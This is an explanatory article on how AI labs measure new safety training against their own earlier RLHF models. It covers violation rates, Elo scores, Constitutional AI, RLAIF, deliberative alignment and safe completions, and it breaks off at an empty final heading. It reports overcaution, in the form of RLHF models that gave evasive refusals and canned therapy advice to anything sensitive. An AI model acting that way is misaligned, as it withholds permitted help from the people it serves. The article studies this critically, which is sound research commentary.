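# Measuring new safety training against a lab's own earlier RLHF models: how the comparison can mislead

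## What a baseline is, and why labs compare new models with their own old ones

A baseline is the model or method that researchers measure a new one against. A score means little without one. If a chatbot gives harmful help on 3% of test prompts, a reader can judge that figure only by knowing how other chatbots do on the same prompts, or how much harm someone is prepared to accept. Developers of large language models mostly get their baseline by running the same tests on a model they released earlier. When a lab announces a new way of making its models safer, its evidence is usually a comparison of this kind, and the older model is often one that the lab trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

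### How a model gets its behaviour

Training starts with pretraining, in which a developer trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about executive orders, a gambling law and facts about the calendar. Post-training is everything a developer does after pretraining to turn such a network into an assistant. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, stay honest and behave as intended.

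RLHF is one way to do that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard method, which OpenAI used to turn its pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

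In RLHF, safety training comes from people's choices between replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected two sets of these choices. In one, workers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, which gave the reward model examples of what to mark down. When an AI model makes some or all of the choices instead, the procedure is called RLAIF.

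RLHF is no longer the whole of post-training. Lambert places it after training to imitate good answers and before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. A model that a lab calls "our earlier RLHF model" has therefore had a good deal of other training too.

### What the tests count

The simplest safety measure is the violation rate, which is the share of test prompts on which a model's answer breaks the safety policy used for grading. A person or another model judges whether each answer breaks the policy. A model that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero but would be useless, so labs also count unjustified refusals, which are refusals of requests that the policy allows.

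Labs publish these figures in a system card (Google calls it a model card), the document that accompanies a new model and reports its test results. These cards now cover much more than refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, made-up facts, deception of users, and how easily a monitor can follow the model's reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one underlying model, reports the harmless response rate, which is 100% minus the violation rate, for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Every model in its table is a Claude model. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds ahead of the user's words), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time and the previous release, Claude Opus 5, 96.34%. The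 violation rates were therefore 5.33% and 3.66%, so the new model broke policy about one and a half times as often as the old one. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website, the new model did better, with a violation rate of 0.47% against 1.46% for Opus 5. Anthropic adds that its grading is deliberately strict, and that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but still contained procedural detail. Unjustified refusals without the system prompt were rare for both models, at 0% and 0.09%. Even a comparison between two models from one lab, on one set of prompts, therefore needs to state the test configuration before anyone can say which model is safer.

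Counting violations suits requests with a clear right answer. For everything else, labs often show a grader two answers side by side and ask which is better, then turn the results into Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess. The scores are fitted so that the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Two models with equal Elo scores should each win 50% of comparisons. A model rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64%, one rated 200 points higher about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. The reward model's scores are the same quantity on another scale. Bai and colleagues convert one point of reward into about 174 points of Elo, which is a win rate of 73%.

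Only the gaps between scores have meaning, and only within one pool of models that the same graders judged under the same conditions. *Safe RLHF* (2023) fitted its scores from a starting value of 1,200, but starting from zero would have given the same predictions. Gaps are also hard to compare between pools. Bai and colleagues found that the scores of their simpler models were closer together than those of comparable models in an earlier study. They attributed most of this to a changed setting for how the models pick words, but they also suspected that the graders might have been different people, or might have come to expect more after spending their time mostly with better models.

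The size of the measured gain also depends on the grader. The *Safe RLHF* team compared its final model with the model it had started from. Human graders put the gap in helpfulness at 364 Elo points, while GPT-4 put it at 245. Those gaps correspond to win rates of 89% and 80%. The researchers described the two sets of judgements as almost consistent, which is fair for the direction of the change, but anyone quoting its size would need to say which grader the figure came from.

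An Elo gap also does not measure how good either model is on its own. A model can win 64% of comparisons on harmlessness and still regularly give dangerous answers, as long as its opponent gives worse ones.

### Three baselines for three claims

Labs can use three kinds of baseline. A *predecessor baseline* is an earlier model from the same lab, used as released. A *retrained baseline* is a model newly trained with the old method for the comparison, ideally from the same starting model as the new method. An *external baseline* is a model or training recipe from outside the lab.

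The difference matters because readers tend to take one table of results as support for three separate claims: that this product is safer than the last one, that the new training method caused the gain, and that the model is safe by some outside or absolute standard. To see how these claims differ, suppose a lab's current model has a violation rate of 4%, and its new model, trained with a new safety method, has a rate of 2% on the same prompts with the same grader.

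That is enough to say that the new product is safer than the last, at least on this test. The predecessor is the right baseline for that claim because a customer who switches products gets all the changes at once and doesn't need to know which of them made it safer.

To measure how much the new method contributed, the lab has to run its old method on the new starting model. Suppose the violation rate fell from 4% for the old model to 2% for the new one, and the old method on the new starting model gives 2.5%. Then 1.5 points of the 2-point drop came from something other than the new method, perhaps a better pretrained model, and the new method accounts for the remaining half point. This comparison is a form of ablation, an experiment that changes one part of the training and holds the rest fixed.

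To claim that the model is safe by an outside standard, the lab needs either an external baseline or a limit that it fixed in advance. If a rival's model scores 1% on the same test, the new model is an improvement but still worse than the rival's. If the lab had decided that anything above 0.5% was too dangerous to release, the new model fails, even though the violation rate fell from 4% to 2%. These results can all be true at once, and nobody could work out the 2.5%, the 1% or the 0.5% from the 4% and the 2%.

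A lab that claims a new model is safer than its last one has to say which earlier model it means. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Instant with two earlier models, the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August version in every category of disallowed content it tested, but did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. It also warned that it had built the test from conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent average use. Such error rates can be used to rank two models, but not to estimate how often users will get a harmful answer.

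InstructGPT is an early example of a lab using several baselines at once. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. But GPT-3 was a weak baseline, because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. So the researchers also tested it with an introductory prompt meant to get it to do so. Two of them had competed to write the prompt, with an hour each. Against the prompted GPT-3, the preference fell to 71%. The prompt roughly halved the gap in Elo terms, from about 300 points to about 155.

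Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of language tasks with written instructions that researchers outside their lab had assembled. InstructGPT won 78% of comparisons against the FLAN version and 79% against the T0 version. All of these models started from the same pretrained GPT-3, so a better starting model cannot explain the wins. This makes the design cleaner than comparing two releases. However, the test prompts came from customers of early InstructGPT models, and the researchers thought such prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the comparison with GPT-3 on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results barely changed.

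The 85% figure reflects contractors' judgments of overall quality, so it does not establish safety. Results on separate tests were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, and it showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias.

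### Why labs test against themselves

The best reason for labs to compare a new model with their own old ones is to catch regressions, places where the new model does worse than the one it replaces. Fable 5.1, for example, had a higher violation rate than the model it replaced, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to illegal substances. Developers can act on that finding, which a ranking against rivals would not have shown.

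Comparison with older models can also reveal a regression while there is still time to fix it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the three weeks before its release and described the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One test consisted of requests for help evading biological screening. With OpenAI's separate filtering systems switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused them under the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request on the test. Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so only one of several layers of protection had failed. Although SecureBio is an outside tester, its baseline was OpenAI's own earlier models, and without them the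 missing refusals might have seemed normal.

SecureBio could do this only because OpenAI gave it versions that the public never sees. A lab has this kind of access to all its own models. It holds the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), and it can test snapshots from the middle of training or "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which Anthropic describes in its card. It can also rerun an old model whenever it changes a test. Anthropic does this, and notes that its figures for earlier models differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates to the tests. A reader who compared the figures in last year's card and this year's would be comparing different tests as well as different models.

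A lab's old and new models are also meant to follow much the same policy, so a violation means much the same thing for both. A rival may have decided to allow what this lab forbids, and its model would then score badly for behaving as its makers intended. Comparisons between developers have other problems too, and Lambert advises treating slightly different scores in two companies' announcements as equal. In one project Lambert cites, most scores for reasoning models had a standard deviation of between 0.25 and 1.5 points when researchers repeated the test with nothing changed, and different prompts or settings can move scores further. Lambert thinks only work on one's own models comes close to being repeatable. Anthropic takes most of the figures for other developers' models in its card from published results or public leaderboards, and has not run those tests itself.

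Finally, a predecessor is a cheap baseline because the lab has already paid to train it and only needs to generate and grade some new answers. Retraining a baseline with the old method costs much more. Lambert estimates that a single experimental run in current research on scaling up reinforcement learning takes 10,000 to 100,000 hours of processor time on specialised chips. A lab that spends this much on its old method gets a model it doesn't intend to sell. Labs therefore have a standing reason to skip the one comparison that could show whether the new method works.

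## How Constitutional AI was tested against Anthropic's own RLHF models

At least one well-known safety paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), included a retrained baseline. It described how Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless without asking people which of its replies were harmful, and compared the chatbot with RLHF models trained for that purpose. The paper appeared in December 2022, eight months after Bai and colleagues' paper on helpful and harmless RLHF, and many of the same people wrote both. The RLHF models were new too, so it would be wrong to summarize the result as the new method beating Anthropic's old models. However, the human labels behind those models, which recorded which reply a worker chose, were old. This matters a good deal for what the comparison can show.

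### Critique, revision and AI labels

Constitutional AI has two stages. The first begins with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only to be helpful. The team gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, told it to point out what was harmful in each reply, and then told it to rewrite the reply. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, but its revised reply calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. For each round of critique and revision, the team drew a principle at random from a written set of 16, called the "constitution". After four rounds per prompt, the team trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful answers.

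The second stage was RLHF with a language model, instead of people, judging harmlessness. The model from the first stage wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. Another language model was given both replies and a principle, such as choosing the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give, and assigned a probability to each. These probabilities served as the harmlessness labels. The team produced 182,831 of them, mixed them with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as usual. In a variant, the judging model wrote out its reasoning before it chose.

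### The baselines

The main comparison used models with 52 billion parameters. Anthropic trained one RLHF baseline on human labels for helpfulness only, and a second on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers then chatted with two models at once and picked the reply they preferred at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots (saved copies of models of various sizes at various points in training). Anthropic converted these choices into Elo scores.

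The constitutional models scored as more harmless than either kind of RLHF model, and as less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If the workers' harmlessness comparisons were spread evenly, each snapshot took part in about 680 of them, which would give a win rate near 50% a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or 26 Elo points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because each conversation produced several comparisons, but the more serious doubts are about what the workers were comparing.

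Anthropic had improved its pretrained models since April, so a constitutional model built on the new ones might have beaten the April models even if the constitution had added nothing. Retraining the RLHF baselines from the improved models removed that doubt. Bai and colleagues also reused the April settings for every reinforcement learning run and trained all the models on the same pool of about 1.28 million prompts. The table compares the constitutional model with the RLHF baseline trained for both qualities.

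| Part of the training | RLHF baseline | Constitutional model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | improved since April | improved since April |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | shared pool | shared pool |
| Settings for reinforcement learning | as in April | as in April |
| Helpfulness labels | human | human |
| Where reinforcement learning starts | pretrained model | model already trained on revised replies |
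| Harmlessness labels | human, from the period of the April paper | AI, made for the December paper |

The last two rows are the differences that Anthropic left in place. A comparison of the two complete methods should include the different starting points, because learning from revised replies is half of Constitutional AI. But the different starting points are a flaw if the claim is that AI labels are better than human ones, because that first stage had already made the model more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model from which the RLHF runs began. Testing that claim would require another model that starts from the one trained on revised replies and then learns from human harmlessness labels.

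Besides their source, the labels differed in format and possibly in number. The April paper reports about 44,000 human comparisons for harmlessness. If the new baseline used only those, its reward model saw about a quarter as many harmlessness comparisons as the constitutional one. The AI labels were also graded, such as a 70% chance that one reply was better, whereas the April team had treated each human choice as a plain win or loss. Bai and colleagues found that graded AI labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. Some of the constitutional model's lead could therefore come from the number or format of its labels. Identical settings can also suit one method better than the other.

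In April, Bai and colleagues had controlled for this kind of explanation when they wanted to show that comparisons gathered from newer models made better training data. They trained two models with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each, so that only the mix of data differed. The main comparison in December has no such control for the source of the labels.

### The raters got new instructions

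The largest problem is that the old labels rewarded refusals. For the April paper, Anthropic recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which supplied about 80% of the data, and the freelance site Upwork, and let them decide for themselves which of two replies was more harmful. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was rarely the more harmful one, so a model could easily score well by refusing. Bai and colleagues reported that some of their models ended up giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". But workers always continued the conversation from the more harmful reply, so beyond the first turn the data contained few good answers to hostile users for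 a model to learn from.

One aim of Constitutional AI was to remove this evasiveness. For the December comparisons, Anthropic used workers from a different vendor, Surge AI, and told them, under a new rule, to choose the reply that engaged with the request and explained the objection when two were equally harmless. The constitutional models were almost never evasive, while the RLHF baseline trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness often was. The new rule penalised refusing, which the labels used to train this baseline had favoured.

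Bai and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their old labels probably trained the reward model to favour evasive replies, and that the new rule probably lowered the score of the baseline trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness and raised the score of the helpful-only baseline. The two kinds of RLHF model were far apart on harmlessness in April but much closer in December, and the team names the new rule as the likely reason.

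An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two models never give a harmful answer. One of them gives evasive replies to 60% of the test prompts and the other is never evasive. Under the old instructions neither reply is more harmful, so raters choose at random and each model wins half the time. Under the new rule, the open model wins every one of the 60% and, by chance, half of the remaining 40%:

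0.60 + 0.40 / 2 = 0.80

An 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 240 Elo points, with no difference in harm between the two models. With a much lower evasion rate of 20%, the gap would still be 70 points.

The rule can also give the more harmful model the better harmlessness score. Suppose the open model gives harmful answers to a random 5% of the prompts, and the evasive model still gives none. Raters now choose the evasive model on those 5%, but on the other 95% they still choose the open model 80% of the time. The open model therefore wins 76% of all comparisons (0.95 × 0.80) and leads by about 200 Elo points on a scale labelled "harmlessness". Nothing suggests that Anthropic's models were like this, but we could not rule it out from the Elo scores alone.

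Anthropic still had good reason to want its models to explain themselves, since a canned refusal doesn't help people who ask about a sensitive subject for legitimate reasons. Constitutional AI also makes it easier to change what a model is trained to do. A lab can write a few new sentences in the constitution instead of replacing thousands of outdated human labels, an advantage Bai and colleagues list among their reasons for developing the method. When early constitutional models became preachy, adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts, the team reworded some principles to discourage overreaction. So the Elo gap partly reflects how quickly the new method can follow a new goal, which is useful but different from AI judging harm better than people do.

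The same difficulty affects a supporting test in the paper. The team tested whether language models could pick the better of two replies in 438 comparisons written by Anthropic's researchers, and found that the largest models were becoming competitive with a reward model trained on human labels. Of these comparisons, 217 were new and harder, and in some of them the evasive reply was the wrong answer. A reward model that had learned from the old labels to give evasive replies higher scores would do worse on those comparisons, whether or not it could recognise harm.

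At least one popular account left out these details. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Constitutional AI* (2023) reproduced the Elo graph and concluded that the technique was cheaper, easier to control and "also more effective", but did not mention that the raters had new instructions.

### A test of harm on its own

The December paper also includes a test that scores one model at a time, which avoids most of this problem. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked workers to try to make a single model produce something harmful, and then to rate their success from 0 to 4. The team trained a language model to predict this rating from the text of the conversation. They then used it to score 256 answers from each model to each of 64 hand-picked prompts that they had kept out of training.

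By this measure, the helpful-only RLHF model became more harmful during training. The RLHF model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness became steadily less harmful, so the old method, with the old labels, was also reducing harm. Both versions of the constitutional model became steadily less harmful too.

Late in training, the harmlessness Elo of the RLHF baseline trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness fell, even though its predicted harm was also falling. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was growing more evasive, which would make it less harmful but also less appealing to raters, who had been told to mark evasive answers down. This suggests that the "harmlessness" scale measured a mix of low harm and willingness to engage.

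The team warns that the test's scores may be poorly calibrated, since different workers may have used the five-point scale differently. Generating 256 answers per prompt gives a precise average for each prompt, but the researchers used only 64 prompts, which they had chosen by hand. The scores are also a model's predictions of how workers would have rated the answers, rather than actual ratings. The test is stronger evidence that both methods reduced harm than it is for any ranking of the two.

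### What the paper does establish

Without using any human harmlessness labels, Anthropic trained a model that raters found less harmful than its helpful-only starting point and that was almost never evasive. This is the paper's strongest result, and it does not depend on beating RLHF. Before 2022, it was far from obvious that a language model's own judgements, guided by about a page of principles, could replace those labels. The model was also less harmful than its starting point on the absolute harm test, and its loss of helpfulness was small.

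"No human labels" applies only to harm. People supplied all 135,296 helpfulness labels. They also wrote the principles, a few worked examples for the judging model, and 42,496 of the hostile prompts. If the method replaced the roughly 44,000 harmlessness comparisons from April, it removed about a quarter of the human labels. It avoids more labeling each time a lab changes its policy, because the lab would otherwise have to collect the harmlessness labels again.

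The comparison also supports a claim about the two training recipes as wholes. Raters who disliked evasion preferred the output of Constitutional AI, as Anthropic ran it in late 2022, to that of RLHF on the labels Anthropic had at the time. That may have been enough for a company deciding which of the two to use next. But it left open whether AI labels would beat human labels collected under the same instructions.

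### Swapping only the labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) pointed out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that Anthropic's paper had not directly compared human and AI feedback. To do so, they trained pairs of models from the same starting point, a very small version of PaLM 2, on the same prompts and the same pairs of replies. The only intended difference was whether people or a large version of PaLM 2 had chosen between the replies.

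Using AI labels instead of human labels made no detectable difference on two of the three tasks. Human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the starting model in 71% of comparisons for summarising and 63% for helpful conversation. The figures for the model trained on human labels were 73% and 64%. When the evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summarising and 52% for helpful conversation.

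The exception was harmlessness. Evaluators judged 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. Training on human labels therefore cut harmful answers by a third, and training on AI labels cut them by two thirds. Because evaluators judged each answer on its own as harmless or harmful, a bare refusal could count as harmless. The 12-point gap between human and AI labels therefore cannot be explained by a rule against evasion like Anthropic's, so it is much better evidence for AI labels than the 2022 Elo scores.

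But it is evidence against one set of human labels, because Lee and colleagues took theirs from Anthropic's April 2022 collection. There were already signs that these labels were weak. Bai and colleagues had found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a later outside audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the replies that the collection marks as the less harmful of a pair. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model had refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were still harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

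A reward model learns from the difference between two replies, so it can still learn something when a bad reply beats a terrible one. But data in which one reply in nine is a good answer gives little idea of what a good answer looks like. In the Google experiment, the AI judge agreed with the human labels on about 72% of the harmlessness pairs. If the worker had chosen badly in many of the other 28%, a careful human labeller would also have improved on the original labels. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 12 points comes from AI being a good judge and how much from the April labels being poor.

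The size of the AI judge also complicates the comparison. PaLM 2 Large is far bigger than the model it was helping to train, and Lee and colleagues note that learning from its labels can be seen as a form of distillation, in which a small model picks up some of a larger one's ability. They report testing a judge of the same size as the trained model on summarising and helpful conversation, but not on harmlessness, where AI labels had their clear win. On summarising, evaluators preferred the result to the starting model 68% of the time, against 71% with the large judge, a difference that was not statistically significant. On helpful conversation, the small judge scored answers directly during training, without a reward model, and evaluators preferred the result to the starting model 66% of the time. The team also estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling,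 which would make AI labels attractive even if they were only as good.

A smaller experiment made the same swap on Anthropic's data. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), a team had an AI relabel the April conversations using a changing selection of safety rules, then trained one reward model on the new labels and another on the original human labels. The team concluded that its rules could improve on the human annotations. However, it tested the reward models on a standard reward-model benchmark, and a better reward model does not guarantee a safer chatbot.

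### Constitutional AI on open models

Most work on the method outside Anthropic has used small models whose weights anyone can download, and has tested whether the method works at all. Some of it reuses Anthropic's material. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, for example, took its hostile prompts from the April collection. Other projects have aims other than reducing harm. *Open Character Training* (2025) adapts the method to give three open models any of 11 personas, each with its own hand-written constitution.

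How well a model follows its constitution seems to depend on how the principles are worded. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that principles saying what to aim for matched people's preferences better than principles saying what to avoid. After training, though, their models did well on the principles about what to avoid and struggled with those about what to aim for. The researchers also got strong safety results using 15 of 58 candidate principles, so a longer constitution is not necessarily better.

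The choice of starting model can also matter. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested critique and revision on four models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, without any further training. They first disabled the models' refusals so that existing safety training would not account for the results. The two models built on Meta's Llama then removed the harmful content from many of their answers. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques even suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. However, disabling refusals had also damaged Gemma and Qwen more in other respects. Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell by 20 points, to near the level of guessing. The experiment may therefore have partly measured how much disabling refusals had damaged each model.

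The closest thing to a full replication is Zhang's *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025). Zhang put the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 through both stages, but used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between replies and a simpler training algorithm instead of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Harmful prompts succeeded 71% of the time against the baseline and 42% against the constitutional model. Helpfulness scores fell by 9.8%. The trained model also ended some answers by repeating its goodbyes over and over, a fault Anthropic had not reported. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revised replies it was trained on.

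Zhang's baseline was the same Llama model after training to follow instructions and before any safety training. This baseline is much easier to beat than the one Anthropic chose in 2022. The comparison also included no version trained on human harmlessness labels, so the drop from 71% to 42% doesn't show how RLHF would have done. In a follow-up project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang used a second AI model to clean the training data. Training then ran without the earlier signs of collapse, but Zhang had not yet tested whether the resulting model was safer or more helpful.

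## Separating the training method from everything else that changed

Lee and colleagues could change the labels and keep everything else the same because they were training small models for an experiment. A company releasing a new product changes many things at once. GPT-5 Thinking differs from its predecessor, o3, in architecture, training data and general ability, as well as in safety training. When several causes change together and we can't separate their effects, the causes are confounded.

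A new model usually starts from a better pretrained network, trained on different data and with more computing power. It may reason for longer before it answers, which can change how often it breaks policy even when the weights stay the same. The developer may also have rewritten the system prompt or added filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests or answers. Removing Anthropic's system prompt, with no change in training, made Claude Fable 5.1 break policy about eleven times as often.

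The old model can change too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that its figures for o3 come from the latest live version and may differ from those published at o3's launch.

### Four models instead of two

To separate the safety method from the starting model, a lab can train four models, one for each combination of old and new. Here are some invented violation rates:

| | Old safety method | New safety method |
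|---|---|---|
| Old starting model | 10% | 9% |
| New starting model | 6% | 4% |

The lab already sells the model with the 10% violation rate and is about to release the one with the 4% rate. It can truthfully announce that violations fell by 60%, but the new method accounts for only 2 of the 6 percentage points, because the old method would have reached 6% on the new starting model. On the old starting model, the new method lowers the rate by only 1 point.

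The method's effect depends on which model the lab applies it to, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size is the difference between the method's two effects:

(6 − 4) − (10 − 9) = 1 point

The full drop of 6 points therefore consists of 4 points from the new starting model, 1 point from the new method, and 1 point that appears only when the lab uses both. The safety team could credit that last point to its method and report a 2-point reduction. The pretraining team could credit it to the new starting model and report a 5-point reduction, since the rate falls from 9% to 4% when both models have the new method. Both calculations would be correct. The 2-point figure is the useful one for a lab choosing a method for its next product, because the lab won't ship the old starting model again. An outside developer with a weaker model might learn more from the 1-point figure.

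Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the units. In the table, the method removes a tenth of violations on the old starting model and a third on the new one. If the final rate had been 5.4% instead of 4%, the method would have removed a tenth on both, so there would be no interaction in relative terms. But there would still be one in percentage points, because the method would have lowered the rate by 1 point on the old model and only 0.6 on the new.

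Interactions are also hard to measure. Suppose the lab tests each of the four models on 2,000 separate prompts. The margin of error is about 1.6 points for the 6-point headline drop and about 1.3 points for the method's 2-point effect on the new model. The interaction combines the sampling errors of all four models, so its margin is about 2.3 points, too wide to distinguish a 1-point interaction from none. If the lab can train only one extra model, the most useful is the new starting model trained with the old method. That model is a fair baseline only if the lab tunes the old method as carefully as the new one.

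### When the new method needs the new model

Sometimes one of the four models can't exist. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a safety method for the company's o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI first trained such a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then added the relevant safety policy to each prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and trained the model on them with the policy removed from the prompts. This taught the model to recall the policy without being shown it. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, in which a judge model with access to the policy scored the answers.

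OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and at answering harmless requests. But o1 had two advantages over GPT-4o, the safety method and the ability to reason in a chain of thought. Nobody could separate them by applying the method to GPT-4o, which had no chain of thought in which to recall a policy. The useful baseline would be a reasoning model with the older kind of safety training.

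*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) includes ablations of its method. It reports that the first stage gave the model a strong tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning refined this reasoning. This is a reason to keep both stages, but it doesn't show how much of o1's lead over GPT-4o came from being able to reason at all. The paper also credits o1's stronger reasoning with making the method more effective, which implies that the method's effect depends partly on how well the model reasons.

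The starting model can matter even after this training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base models they were trained from.

### Safe completions in the laboratory and in the product

OpenAI came closer to the four-model design with its next method. Under the older training, models learned to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could fail. o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a firework composition, but refused when the same question was worded a little more suspiciously.

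Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of the apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, one reward model rates the answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another rates its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A detailed but dangerous answer gets no reward because its safety score is 0. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets little reward. A refusal with an explanation and a safer alternative gets more, so training encourages the model to help as far as the policy allows.

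In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The models had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The researchers also compared two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many ways besides their safety training. For each comparison, reviewers outside OpenAI judged answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

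| Reviewers' judgements | Controlled experiment: refusal training → safe completions | Products: o3 → GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| Average safety score, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 → 2.57 | 2.46 → 2.59 |
| Reduction in clearly unsafe answers | 33% | 50% |
| How often each model was the more helpful | 30% → 53% | 32% → 56% |

The method helps. In the controlled experiment, the average safety score rose by 0.06 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance but is only about half the 0.13-point gain between the products. The gain in helpfulness was almost as large as between the products.

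The controlled experiment used a different starting model, so it doesn't show that the method caused exactly half of GPT-5's gain. Yuan and colleagues suggest that safe completions suit stronger models especially well. If so, the method may have improved GPT-5 more than it improved the smaller model. But GPT-5 might have been safer than o3 even with refusal training. Comparing GPT-5 with a refusal-trained version could distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

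The two comparisons differ most on openly malicious requests. Yuan and colleagues used an AI grader on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts and found that GPT-5 Thinking was 10 percentage points safer than o3 on the openly malicious ones. In the controlled experiment, the two training methods were about equally safe on such requests, though safe completions improved safety on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, GPT-5 Thinking was much safer than o3, but the controlled experiment showed only more helpful answers and no safety gain. Anyone who saw only the product comparison would credit the method with improvements that did not appear when only the method changed.

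OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour around this time. The new policy is based on whether an answer would materially help someone do harm, rather than on whether the user is asking for instructions. Yuan and colleagues do not say which version they used to train the refusal model in the controlled experiment. The human reviewers saw neither policy, so their ratings, at least, can't reflect a grading rule that changed to suit the new method.

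The GPT-5 system card attributes gains to the method more freely. It compares GPT-5's fast model, which doesn't reason at length, with GPT-4o, and credits safe completions for statistically significant improvements on requests about illicit acts. The same table shows statistically significant declines on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, which OpenAI did not attribute to safe completions. OpenAI noted that o4-mini scored about as badly on the hate speech and that the sexual content was of low severity. The controlled experiment gives some support for crediting safe completions with the gains on illicit requests, but the comparison with GPT-4o can't show that the method caused those gains and had nothing to do with the declines.

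### Changing only the training data

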